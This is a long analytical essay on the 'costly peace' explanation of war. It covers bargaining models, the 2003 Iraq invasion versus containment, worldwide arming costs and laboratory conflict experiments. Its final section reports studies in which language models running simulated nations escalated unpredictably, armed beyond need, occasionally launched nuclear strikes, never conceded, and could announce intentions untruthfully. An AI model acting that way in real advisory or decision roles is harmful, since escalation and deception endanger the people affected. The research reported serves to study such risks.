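Peace costs least when neither side has an army. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2021 model, such a peace can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, if war is destructive enough. Part of each state's output is safe from seizure. The two states decide at the same time how much to arm and whether to declare war, so either could beat a rival that expected peace with only a few weapons. An unarmed peace therefore holds only if each state prefers it to an easy victory, which is a stricter condition than preferring it to a war in which both sides arm.

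In the simplest case, a war destroys only part of the contested output. Suppose the two states together produce 100 and a war would destroy 55% of whatever they fight over, leaving 45%. A state that produces 40 gains by attacking, because it gives up 40 to win 45. If it produced more than 45, it would lose by attacking. The share of output open to seizure doesn't affect this, because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The richer state can remove the incentive to attack by handing over slightly more than 5. If all the output were contestable, the richer state would keep about 55 after this transfer, far more than the average of 11.25 that each state would have after a war in which both armed.

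Both states can get more than the share of contested output that would survive a war only if that share is less than half. Unarmed peace is therefore impossible in this case unless a war would destroy at least half of the output.

The requirement is easier to meet if a war also damages output that nobody can seize. Suppose two equally rich states face a war that would destroy the same share of everything. If all output is open to seizure, an unarmed peace is possible only if the war would destroy at least half of everything. If half of output is safe from seizure, the war need only destroy a third. If nine-tenths is safe, about 9% is enough, because the attacker would damage everything it owns for a small prize. This suggests that secure property and the prospect of a destructive war can partly replace armies.

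The model probably overstates how hard it is to keep an unarmed peace, because it assumes that a tiny force is certain to defeat an unarmed country. Conquering a large population takes more than that, even if it has no army. But the model has only one period, so it leaves out the victor's gain from never having to arm again. As the province example showed, that gain makes a surprise attack more tempting.

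### Offence, defence and the worst place to be

The cost of deterrence depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to attack than to defend with the same amount of arms. In the province, an attacker needed twice the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. Bressler and colleagues count everything that changes this ratio, including technology, geography, military doctrine and morale. The balance can therefore differ between pairs of countries with the same weapons. For example, the English Channel made it harder for France to attack Britain than to attack Germany. The balance can also change without new weapons, as it did when Germany grouped its tanks into separate divisions that could move faster than infantry.

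In the traditional view, an offensive advantage forces states to spend more to deter each other and favors the side that strikes first. Even when both prefer peace, each may attack because it expects the other to. If defenders have the advantage, a state that expects an attack does better to wait for it, so fear of attack alone doesn't lead it to start a war.

Bressler and colleagues accept that this holds during peace, but argue that further increases in offensive advantage can help once war is unavoidable. They extend Fearon's model by treating a war as a series of operations, each of which either ends the war or leads to a stalemate and another operation. Stalemates become rarer as offensive advantage grows. In their model, a war lasts three operations on average if an attacker needs twice the defender's arms for an even chance, two if it needs the same amount, and one and a half if it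 needs half as much.

The table below applies this to the province. Each operation costs each state 2/3, so the case where the attacker needs twice the defender's arms is the same as the earlier case where the war cost 2.

| Attacker's arms needed for even odds, relative to the defender's | Average cost of war to each state | Outcome | Expected value for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.33 | Peace, each spends 0.01 a year | 4.88 |
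| 3 times | 2.67 | Peace, each spends 0.04 a year | 4.60 |
| 2 times | 2.00 | Peace, each spends 0.20 a year | 3.00 |
| Equal | 1.33 | War | 3.17 |
| Half | 1.00 | War | 3.50 |
| A quarter | 0.83 | War | 3.67 |

In the example, the states are best off when defence is strong and worst off in the middle of the range. If attackers became slightly more effective than in the third row, peace would fail and each state would expect only about 2.5 from a long war. A larger shift, from the third row to the fifth, would leave both better off on average, because a short war that ends the rivalry would replace an expensive peace. Bressler and colleagues emphasize this result and describe the relation between offensive advantage and welfare as U-shaped.

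Offensive advantage can also reduce how much states spend on a war. When the attacker is far more likely to win, striking first matters more than having extra arms. If two equally armed states are also equally effective, a state that increases its arms by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. If attackers are four times as effective, the same increase adds only 0.16 points. The table does not show this effect because the prize is so large that both states spend their whole income on the war in every case.

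Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both effects. In central Europe his soldiers could live off rich farmland and reach an enemy capital quickly. In 1805 he attacked Austria with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. The next year he attacked Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, so for the invasion of 1812 he spent months assembling 685,000 men and their supplies. It was by far his costliest campaign, and most of the army died, deserted or fell into enemy hands. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers a few campaigns by one general, and by 1812 Napoleon also had a larger empire to recruit from.

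The argument also requires that winning be better than staying at peace. Bressler and colleagues call a war "Pyrrhic" if peace would be better than even a certain victory. In that case nobody attacks, whatever the balance between offence and defence. Two countries with nuclear weapons are in this position if each could still retaliate after being struck first. If one of them could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, nuclear weapons would instead give the attacker an extreme advantage.

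The model has only two states, so it leaves out the arms a state would still need against third parties and the chance that neighbours join the war to stop a conqueror. The two states also know the offense-defense balance exactly. France and Germany misjudged it in 1914, when both launched large offensives believing that attackers had the advantage, and the Western Front then barely moved for years. Fearon argued in 1995 that the best evidence about the balance is how long wars last and whether they end in decisive battles. A government deciding whether a war would be short doesn't yet have that evidence.

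## Evidence from states: Iraq and the world's arms bill

The figures for the province show that a costly peace could lead to war, but they are invented. Coe's account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq is the most developed attempt to show that a costly peace led to an actual war.

The Gulf War of 1991 drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States then relied on containment, a lasting and costly effort to keep a rival from gaining a dangerous capability without going to war. It included economic sanctions, weapons inspections, no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and occasional air strikes. In the condition for war, the cost of containment takes the place of the arms bill A. The United States paid for most of the forces, while Iraq's costs came mainly from the damage to its economy.

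### How containment works in the model

In Coe's model, the United States and Iraq dispute a bundle of issues, including influence over Iraq's neighbours, control of oil and the treatment of the Iraqi people. In each period the United States decides whether to contain Iraq, and then either attacks or proposes a division of the issues. Iraq can accept the proposal or fight, and every war is decisive. If Iraq accepts, it also decides whether to try to build nuclear weapons. Chance then determines whether the attempt succeeds and whether the United States notices it.

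Containment makes Iraq less likely to get a bomb and more likely to be caught trying. It also improves the American chance of winning a war and reduces both sides' losses from fighting. Coe does not quantify these effects, but an example shows how they interact. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9.

| | Iraq without containment | Iraq under containment | Iraq with a bomb |
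|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that Iraq gets a bomb | 20% | 1% | – |
| American chance of winning a war | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Yearly cost of a war to the United States | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Yearly cost of a war to Iraq | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Yearly value of fighting to the United States | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Yearly value of fighting to Iraq | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

One of Coe's four assumptions about the real rivalry is that an uncontained Iraq would wait until it had a bomb rather than start a war, even if the United States conceded nothing in the meantime. In the example, waiting is worth about 2.6 to Iraq and attacking at once 0.6. The assumption seems safe, given how badly Iraq lost in 1991 and how close it had then come to building a weapon.

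Another assumption is that the United States would rather fight than let Iraq pursue the bomb freely. If the United States ignored the programme, it would get its way for a few years and then concede 0.4 a year to a nuclear-armed Iraq. Peace on those terms is worth about 7.4 to the United States, while war is worth about 9.2. This is the most doubtful of the four assumptions. Some scholars argued before the invasion that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Iraq, and Coe accepts that many more came to agree after seeing what the war cost. In support of the assumption, Coe notes that the United States had earlier risked war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

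Without containment, the argument also assumes that Iraq would be willing to cheat on any deal. Suppose the United States offered Iraq the most it could without preferring war, about 0.83 in total, to give up the programme. If Iraq continued in secret, it would have a 20% chance of succeeding and gaining about 3.2. If an unsuccessful attempt had a 10% chance of being noticed, Iraq would also run an 8% risk of losing about 0.5. Its expected gain from cheating would be 0.63, against an expected loss of 0.04. The record supports this assumption as well. Inspectors missed major parts of Iraq's weapons programmes until the programmes' director, a member of Saddam's family, defected after a quarrel.

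Finally, containment must work well enough that Iraq gains little by trying to evade it. If Iraq has a 1% chance each year of getting the bomb, pursuing it while receiving no concessions is worth about 0.24 to Iraq, compared with 0.3 for fighting. A small concession that matches the value of fighting is therefore enough to keep the peace. After a decade of containment Iraq still had no bomb, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies thought it was five to seven years from getting one.

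Coe proves that under these assumptions war occurs if and only if containment costs more than war. Iraq gets the value of fighting in either case, so the United States keeps whatever is left and chooses the cheaper option. In the example, war costs the two countries 0.5 in total, plus the cost of the year of containment that precedes it. If containment costs them 0.04 a year, the total is about 0.37, against 0.54 for war, and the United States keeps containing Iraq. If it costs 0.08 a year, and Iraq is no stronger and no closer to a bomb, the total is about 0.73, against 0.58 for war, and the United States attacks.

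### Why 2003

According to Coe, the cost of containment rose between 1991 and 2003 while the expected cost of war fell. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and much of the world blamed the United States. A United Nations programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other goods, and Saddam used the contracts to win over France, Russia and China. Neighbouring countries began to ignore the sanctions, and rising oil prices from 1999 made it more costly to keep Iraqi oil off the market. Meanwhile, American forces became much better at precision bombing and, as in the model, containment itself lowered the expected cost of war, because the sanctions left Iraq's army short of money.

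The United States had also lost a less expensive option. In 1991 it expected Iraqi generals to overthrow Saddam and hoped that sanctions would encourage them. By 1996 Saddam had broken up or driven out every CIA-backed opposition group in Iraq. In 2001 the Bush administration proposed narrower "smart sanctions", but did not offer Iraq's trading partners enough to make up for the business they would lose. Coe argues that the United States could still have contained Iraq, but only by compensating the neighbours, enforcing the sanctions alone and quarrelling with several allies.

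These problems were visible by 1999, so they do not explain the timing of the war. Coe argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the American public willing to support an invasion that many officials already wanted. This is plausible, but it means the cost of containment explains why officials wanted a war but not why they were able to start one. His argument also goes beyond the model, which treats the United States as a single actor with no voters to persuade.

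### What the pre-war estimates show

Coe relies on two studies to judge whether containment looked more expensive than war before the invasion. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Economic Consequences of a War with Iraq*, estimated that a war would cost the United States between about $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade. About $1.2 trillion of the higher figure comes from a possible oil shock and recession. Without effects on oil or the wider economy, the range would be $156 billion to $755 billion.

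In *War in Iraq versus Containment*, Davis, Murphy and Topel (2006) used information available before the invasion to estimate what each option would cost the United States. Their estimates for war ranged from $106 billion to $872 billion. The most expensive scenario was an indecisive war, in which a long occupation ended with another dangerous government and a return to containment.

Containing Iraq used about 28,000 troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft, which Davis and colleagues valued at $14.5 billion a year, or about 4% of the Pentagon's budget. They estimated the total cost at $297 billion, discounting future costs by 2% a year and assuming a 3% yearly chance that Iraq's government would become harmless without a war. The total would be $212 billion with a 5% yearly chance and about $740 billion with no chance. They also considered that a third of the spending might have continued under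 a friendlier Iraqi government, because the forces served other purposes in the region. Excluding that third would reduce the $297 billion to about $200 billion.

The study's higher estimates of the cost of containment, from $350 billion to $700 billion, add the risk of further military threats, later wars and terrorism. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a review on an economics blog, called the study serious work but doubted its assumption that a surviving Saddam would raise the yearly chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points.

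The ranges for war and containment overlap almost completely. At one extreme, containment would have cost more than six times as much as war, and at the other, war would have cost nearly three times as much as containment. Neither study includes diplomatic and political costs. Coe reads the overlap as a sign that informed opinion differed widely, and that the outcome therefore depended on what the people in power believed. The overlap makes the account possible, but it is not evidence that officials thought containment was more expensive or that they fought for that reason.

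Better estimates might not have settled the matter. If the cost of containment rose gradually and the United States attacked as soon as that cost exceeded the cost of war, the two costs would have been nearly equal when the war began. The theory therefore predicts something like the overlap that Coe found, but many other explanations of the war would predict it too.

The estimates also cover only one side's costs, while the proposition compares the combined costs of both countries, and Iraq's were enormous. Davis and colleagues estimated that containment would have continued to cause 10,000 to 30,000 premature Iraqi deaths a year. They judged that more Iraqis would probably die under containment than from a war, but warned that a long civil war could reverse this. When their study appeared in March 2006, the blog Marginal Revolution was already calling the conflict in Iraq a civil war.

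### What the war cost

In January 2006 Davis and colleagues thought the war would probably cost the United States between $410 billion and $630 billion. This was well above their baseline for containment but within the range of their higher estimates, and they found it hard to say which policy was more expensive. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006), in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, put the total above $1 trillion, more than any of those containment estimates. They called their 2008 book *The Three Trillion Dollar War*.

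Coe rightly argues that later figures are irrelevant to why the United States went to war, since its leaders could act only on what they expected at the time. But the figures do matter for the claim that a war caused by costly peace leaves the rivals with more to share, because that holds only if they judge the cost of war correctly. Governments have often been badly wrong about it. Nordhaus notes that Abraham Lincoln's treasury secretary expected the American Civil War to cost the North $240 million, and it cost $3.2 billion. The Pentagon underestimated the cost of the Vietnam War by about 90%. A government can read the yearly cost of its arms in its budget but has to guess the cost of a war. If its guesses tend to be too low, it will sometimes fight when peace would be cheaper.

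### Uncertainty and feared power shifts

Coe discusses three other accounts that treat both sides as rational, by Baliga and Sjöström, by Debs and Monteiro, and by Lake. All rely on uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, or on the fear that Iraq could not be trusted once it had them. In one version, Saddam wanted Iran and his domestic opponents to believe he might still have chemical or biological weapons, so he was unwilling to prove to the United States that he had none.

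Coe replies that a government can hide its resolve but can always let inspectors look for weapons. Saddam would rather have faced Iran or a rebellion than the American army, and he readmitted inspectors in November 2002 once an invasion looked likely. The Bush administration then discounted their reassuring reports, which would be strange if uncertainty were the problem. This is a good argument, but it makes inspections look easier than they were. It is much easier for inspectors to find a weapon than to show that a large country has none. Coe points out that the United States became nearly certain after the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but by then it controlled the country.

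If fear of a power shift caused the 2003 Iraq war, the war should perhaps have come sooner, because Iraq could not credibly promise to forgo nuclear weapons in 1991 either. In the early 1990s the United States caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment and had wide international support for air strikes, but did not invade. Coe concludes that containment had made the expected power shift too small to cause a war.

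The weak point in this reply is that containment was failing by 2002. In a book that year making the case for invasion, the analyst Kenneth Pollack argued that the United States should fight before Iraq got a bomb because a later war would be far worse. This is the usual argument for preventive war, and Coe's history draws heavily on the same book. The war fits the costly-peace account if the United States could still have kept Iraq from getting a bomb, but only at a high price. If containment would have failed whatever the United States spent, the cause was a feared power shift. Coe's model assumes that containment can always keep the yearly chance of a bomb low.

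Some of the costs of containment were also uncertain. Coe counts the danger that Iraq might pass weapons to terrorists as a cost of containment, although intelligence agencies thought this unlikely unless the regime was about to fall. Davis and colleagues estimate that terrorism and the other risks add about $50 billion to $400 billion to its cost. An official who found containment too expensive because of what Iraq might be hiding was responding to both the cost of peace and a lack of information.

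### Three criteria and how hard they are to meet

The Iraq War only partly meets Coe's three criteria for attributing a war to costly peace. The rivals had a way to manage the nuclear problem without fighting, since containment worked for a decade, but whether it could have kept working is disputed.

Both sides must also have expected peace to be expensive, and it was for Iraq. Nordhaus estimated that sanctions had cost it oil revenue worth about six years of national income. The evidence is weaker for the United States, which spent only about 4% of its military budget on containment. Coe can meet the criterion there only by giving a lot of weight to political, diplomatic and security burdens that nobody has measured.

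The hardest thing to show is that no agreement could have cut the cost of peace. Coe argues that Iraq would have cheated on any deal, but the events of late 2002 suggest that it would accept inspections under a credible threat of invasion. Davis and colleagues estimated that each such threat would cost between $13 billion and $26 billion. If the United States had to make the more expensive kind about once every four or five years, containment would cost as much as a $414 billion war. Whether containment was cheaper than war therefore depends on how often Saddam would have tested the policy, which nobody could know.

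Coe considers the evidence for the Iraq account strongly suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence somewhat better supports the weaker claim that the cost of containment was one of several reasons for the war. The same difficulties would arise with most other wars, because the test requires knowing what both sides expected from a peace that never happened. Coe suggests that wars over thrones or secession might also fit this explanation, since dividing a kingdom would leave each half needing its own army, but has not tested this.

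### The world's arms bill

One doubtful case is weak evidence of how often arms are expensive relative to war. Coe and Dalton's *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* compares their costs worldwide between 1960 and 2008 and concludes that arming cost at least three times as much as war. Wars are much more destructive than arms purchases, but they are rare, while nearly every country pays for armed forces every year.

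To compare deaths with money, Coe and Dalton use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and the extra money consumers spend on safer products. They set it at 150 times the average yearly income in the dead person's country. A death therefore counts as $7.5 million where the average income is $50,000, and as $150,000 where it is $1,000. Coe and Dalton defend this as the value that people and governments in each place act on. It also lowers the estimated cost of wars in poor countries, so readers who think every life should count equally will not accept their total for war.

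Countries spend more on arms when they are fighting, so the cost of arming is also hard to separate from the cost of war. Coe and Dalton therefore calculate the totals in two ways. One counts all military spending as arming, and the other moves part of it to the cost of war. The second method counts all of a country's military spending as a cost of war in years when it was fighting for its existence, and 5%, 20% or 40% of it in more limited wars. Coe and Dalton ignore that heavy arming can cause wars and that a war can reduce later arming. Including either effect would make arming look more costly relative to war.

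The total cost of most wars is unknown, and often only the number of battle deaths is available. Coe and Dalton therefore multiply the value of those deaths by a factor that covers other losses such as injuries, famine, destroyed buildings and lost production. They take the factor from the few cases that researchers have studied in detail. The factor is about 10 for Iraq in its 1980s war with Iran and about 34 for the United States in its Iraq war. Both armies were unusually well equipped for their countries' level of income, so Coe and Dalton argue that they lost more equipment and other capital per soldier killed than most armies would. If so, these factors overstate the cost of other wars.

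They apply the factors in two ways. The first draws a straight line between the known cases, so the factor rises steadily with a country's income. The second uses the Iraqi factor for every country at or below Iraq's income and the American factor for every richer country. It gives the highest costs of war possible if the factor never falls as income rises. The table gives the cost of arming as a multiple of the cost of war.

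| Share of military spending in limited wars that counts as a cost of war | Factor rises steadily with income | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| None (all spending counts as arming) | 2.95–3.49 | 1.94–2.24 |
| 5% | 2.25–2.57 | 1.29–1.46 |
| 20% | 2.10–2.40 | 1.20–1.36 |
| 40% | 1.91–2.18 | 1.09–1.23 |

Arming costs more in every case, but "at least three times" holds only with the steadily rising factor and all military spending counted as arming. The more cautious method gives a ratio of at most about two.

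The result also depends on the claim that the factor is lower in poorer countries, and Coe and Dalton have no detailed estimate for any war between very poor ones. If ten civilians die of hunger or disease for every soldier killed in battle, and their lives are valued the same as the soldiers', these deaths alone bring the factor to 11, more than the Iraqi figure. Doubling every factor would eliminate the gap in the more cautious method, even with all military spending counted as arming. Two of the draft's four reference cases, Iran and the American war in Afghanistan, have also not yet been calculated. On the other hand, Coe and Dalton count only what governments spend, so they leave out the cost of underpaid conscripts.

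The choice of years also matters, because the period from 1960 to 2008 contains no world war. Nordhaus puts the direct cost of the Second World War to the United States at 130% of a year's national income. The world now spends a little over 2% of its income on its armed forces. At that rate, the war cost the United States as much as about sixty years of arming, without counting the dead.

Even if the ratio is right, high total spending on arms does not show that any particular war was cheaper than peace. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals like the two states in the province example. Each pair spends 0.05 a year on arms, and a war between them would cost 0.6. No pair gains by fighting, since a war that ended all their arms spending would save only 0.5. If one pair a year went to war by mistake, the world would spend 5 a year on arms and lose 0.6 to war, a ratio of more than eight to one,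 even though each war cost more than it could save.

The world's total also includes residual arming. The wars in Coe and Dalton's data are the ones that deterrence failed to prevent. If arming prevented the most destructive wars, the cost of the wars that occurred is a poor guide to the cost of the wars it prevented. Coe and Dalton's main recommendation is a new effort to limit conventional arms. The total supports this much better than it supports any case for war, because it measures what countries could save by spending less.

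## Experiments with people and language models that can arm

Researchers can't rerun the Iraq crisis with cheaper containment to see whether the United States would still have invaded, but in a laboratory they can set the price of arms, the damage from a fight and the likely length of a rivalry, and see what people choose. A game tests the costly-peace argument only if arming uses up something the players want and winning a fight ends that expense. If either feature is missing, people may still fight, but not to save on arms.

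### Splitting a prize or fighting for it

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, built a game with both features. They paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair had 100 points to share each round, and each player paid 30 points a round for arms, which the instructions called a "standard fee". If both players chose to split, each earned 20 points a round for as long as the match lasted. If either chose to fight, a computer picked the winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. After that, the loser earned nothing, while the winner took the full 100 each round and no longer paid for arms.

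After each round, the match continued with a fixed chance of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which corresponds to δ. Matches lasted one, two or four rounds on average. The players had already spent points on the first round's arms, so a fight saved points only in later rounds, at 60 per round for the two players combined. The expected saving was 0, 60 or 180 points, compared with 30 points of damage from the fight. A player who cared only about average earnings should fight whenever the chance of another round is above one in three.

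| Chance of another round | Average points per player if both split | Average points per player after a fight | Choices to fight | Pairs that stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players fought far more often when the rivalry was likely to last. McBride and Skaperdas took the three probabilities that play would continue from Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In Dal Bó's experiment, a higher chance of continuing made people cooperate more. The difference fits the theory, because a player who loses a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's game can never retaliate.

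The fit is loose in other ways. Players chose to fight about a quarter of the time when fighting cost both of them money on average. At the longest horizon, they chose to split a third of the time, although fighting paid nearly twice as much. Some of those who split were probably avoiding a gamble. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the average gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75, but the share of choices to fight hardly changed.

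A bigger problem is that a longer match raises the winner's prize as well as the total spent on arms. At 0.75, the winner of a fight could expect about 340 points. When the researchers asked the students why they had fought more in longer matches, one said that "the chance of winning more money increased". That student may have been thinking of the prize rather than the arms. An earlier experiment on shifting power, which did not involve arming, also found more conflict when the future mattered more.

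A version of the game in which the winner had to keep spending the whole 60 points a round on arms would help to separate the two motives. With a 0.75 chance of another round, fighting would then be worth 65 points to each player and splitting 80. Players who fight to save on arms should stop fighting, and players who fight for the chance of a large win might not. McBride and Skaperdas varied only the chance of another round, so their results can't separate the two motives.

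The game also leaves out the choices that would let rivals avoid the cost of arming. The players couldn't change how much they spent on arms or agree to spend nothing, and each made a single choice that held for the whole match. The stakes were low too, since losing a fight cost at most 75 cents in the first round. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the relative cost of peace and war when someone else sets both.

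### When people choose their own arms

In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues had 108 students at George Mason University play a game in pairs. Each player bought between zero and five units of arms and saw what the other had bought. If both then chose peace, they divided 100 points each round in proportion to their arms, but paid for the same arms again every round. If either chose to fight, each player's chance of winning was proportional to their arms, and nobody paid for arms after the first round. The chance of another round was always 0.75.

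Smith and colleagues varied the price of a unit and the damage from a fight. In some matches a fight permanently removed 10 points from the prize, however well armed the players were. In others it removed 10 points for every unit either player had bought.

| Price of a unit | Points a fight removed from each round's prize | Average units bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.85 | 139 of 192 (72%) |
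| 10 | 10 for each unit | 3.03 | 90 of 240 (38%) |
| 30 | 10 | 2.65 | 134 of 192 (70%) |
| 30 | 10 for each unit | 1.99 | 132 of 240 (55%) |

The game in the first row is the closest to the earlier one, and its result is similar. It also shows how the waste arises. Two unarmed players who split the prize would earn 200 points each over an average match, but either could take nearly everything by buying a single unit of arms. Smith and colleagues calculated that rational players would each buy five units and then fight, earning an average of 130 points. Players who bought that many and stayed at peace would earn nothing.

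The second row matters more for the theory. In the province example the arms bill could rise while the cost of war stayed the same, but real wars do more damage as arsenals grow. If both players have two units, peace costs them 40 points a round between them, so a fight saves 40 in each of the three later rounds, or 120 in total. Fighting pays if damage is fixed, because it destroys only 40 points over the four rounds, but peace is better if damage depends on arms, because a fight then destroys 160. When damage depends on arms, buying more of them raises the savings and the damage in the same proportion, so the size of the arsenals no longer affects whether war pays.

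A higher price has a different effect, because it makes arming more expensive without making the weapons more destructive. When damage depended on arms, tripling the price raised the share of choices to fight from 38% to 55%. This is probably the best laboratory evidence for costly peace, since players bought fewer weapons and fought more. When damage was fixed, the price made no clear difference, perhaps because most players were already fighting.

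The expensive treatments have a flaw, however. Players in them each spent about 60 to 80 points a round on arms, so a typical pair would have had to spend 120 to 160 points a round to divide 100 in peace. Smith and colleagues rounded any loss on a match up to zero, which happened in roughly 30% of cases at the high price. A player who can't lose money has less reason to avoid a gamble. They tested whether losses led to more fighting and found no significant effect, but the result was close enough to significance that they did not rule it out.

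They also report that with fixed damage each extra unit of arms made a player almost 50% more likely to fight. They seem to have misread their regression, in which the increase is under two percentage points. The comparison between treatments is much stronger evidence, but it still leaves a lot unexplained. In the second row, players chose to fight more than a third of the time, even though peace paid at least as well at every level of arms.

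### Fear, trade and payments

Some of that fighting may come from fear. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), 228 students in Australia played a game in which nobody could gain by attacking. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket". A player with more rockets could pay AU$1.50 to permanently disable the other player, who then lost everything earned so far and 90% of all later earnings. The attacker took none of this money. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike disabled both players.

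Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy a rocket. Yet in 12 of 29 pairs both players bought one in every round, and in 13 pairs somebody struck. After one player pulled ahead, a strike usually followed, often immediately.

Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. When one player began with half a rocket, so that the two could never be equal, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When players could not see each other's rockets, strikes occurred in only 3 of 29 pairs, and one of those was a mistake. Hiding the rockets did not reduce spending, which averaged AU$7.60 per player, compared with AU$7.22 when the rockets were visible. In a further version, players with unequal rockets could bargain each round over AU$7, which replaced their usual earnings for that round if they agreed on a split. A strike ended the bargaining. Strikes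 fell to 7 of 26 pairs, but spending on rockets did not fall.

In the basic version, rockets used up about a quarter of typical earnings, and a successful strike ended the need for them, so this game has both features a test needs. A player who expected to buy ten more rockets could save AU$10 by spending AU$1.50. But a strike could save the pair at most AU$2 a round, and at mid-range earnings it cost the victim about AU$2.30 a round on top of everything earned before. War therefore always left the two players with less in total. The attacker might still have gained, because most of these players had no way to bargain or to pay each other.

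The design also does not separate the wish to save on rockets from the fear of being struck. In the version with a head start, nine players struck in the first round, before either side had bought anything. They may have wanted to avoid a future arms race or just been frightened. Abbink and colleagues think fear was the main motive, though they accept that some players may have wanted to avoid the expense.

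If rivals can pay each other, they should be able to avoid fights that leave both worse off. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, let one player offer the other money to avoid a contest. Offers that bound the recipient to keep the peace reduced conflict, although recipients rejected 30% of them. When the recipient could take the money and fight anyway, theory predicted that nobody would offer any. Such payments still reduced conflict, but less than binding ones.

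Reddmann (2024), in *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict*, studied a game in which an attacker and a defender each received a sum of money every round, and an attacker who spent more on the fight than the defender took whatever the defender had left. When defenders could make unenforced payments to the attacker beforehand, total spending on conflict fell. But attackers did not become significantly less aggressive after being paid, while defenders who had paid spent less on defence and lost more often as a result.

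In a second experiment by Reddmann, arming had a clear opportunity cost. Players had 20 units a round and kept the same partner for 60 rounds. In 59 of 121 pairs, they could also invest in production, which paid 30 units if they put in a required amount, randomly set at 9 or 17 units. A player who armed heavily could therefore rarely produce as well. When players who could produce spent anything on conflict, they spent an average of 38% of their units on it, compared with 54% among pairs that could not produce. Attackers won about as often as before, and the gap between their earnings and the defenders' grew.

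Reddmann calls this chapter *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, but there "costly peace" refers to expensive production. The winner of a fight took only what the loser held in that round, and both players started the next with a new 20 units. No victory was decisive, so D was zero and fighting could never end the cost of arming. The experiment shows that people arm less when they have a better use for their money, but not whether they would fight to stop arming.

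### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight nations run by copies of the same model interact for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements and demilitarisation to nuclear strikes. The simulations started from an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral scenario with no conflict.

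All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in the neutral scenario. They tended to build up their armed forces in response to each other, although they could have disarmed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that the results depend on their prompts, which described some of the nations as wanting to change the world order. The models are also several generations old.

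This is a poor test of costly peace, even though it looks like an arms race. The models chose actions from a menu instead of dividing a budget, so a military build-up used up at most one of their few moves. The researchers scored how far each model escalated, not what its nation had left after paying for arms. Even if weapons had been expensive, two weeks would be too short for savings on arms to make up for the losses of a war. The study does give some reason to worry that models arm more than they need to, which would raise A in any rivalry they managed.

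Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they would do, truthfully or not, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added occasional accidents, in which the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and only that player knew.

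No model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even when it was losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down. Deadlines had a large effect on win rates. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one.

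Victory in Payne's game was usually decisive, with 86% of games ending in a knockout. But the two countries already had their arsenals, and a leader who waited did not pay for another year of deterrence. Deadlines forced a leader who would lose when time ran out to act before then, but that is closer to a power shift than to a rising arms bill. The refusal to concede is a separate problem, because a bargaining range doesn't help if neither side will accept less than it wants. Such leaders could end up at war even if arms were free. Their refusal may partly reflect the game's design, since every game ended with a winner.

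In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o mini read descriptions of five possible military interventions and rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. Chupilkin varied seven details and collected 64,000 answers. Raising the chance of victory from 30% or less to at least 70% added about 23 points to the rating, and strong public support added about 26. Heavier military or civilian casualties, a worse economic shock and wider international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points. Results were similar for most of the other models tested.

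That might suggest that the cost of war influences models less than the prospect of winning, but the comparison depends on the levels chosen. The economic shock, for instance, rose only from 2% of national income to 5%. One of the five stories also closely resembles Iraq in 2003: the country has been under sanctions since a war twelve years earlier. The model was told what an invasion might cost but not what keeping the sanctions would cost, so it could not judge whether war was cheaper than containment, the comparison at the centre of Coe's account.

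*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 25 of them, the model advises a country on whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. The researchers varied the country across versions and asked each of eight models from American and Chinese developers every question five times.

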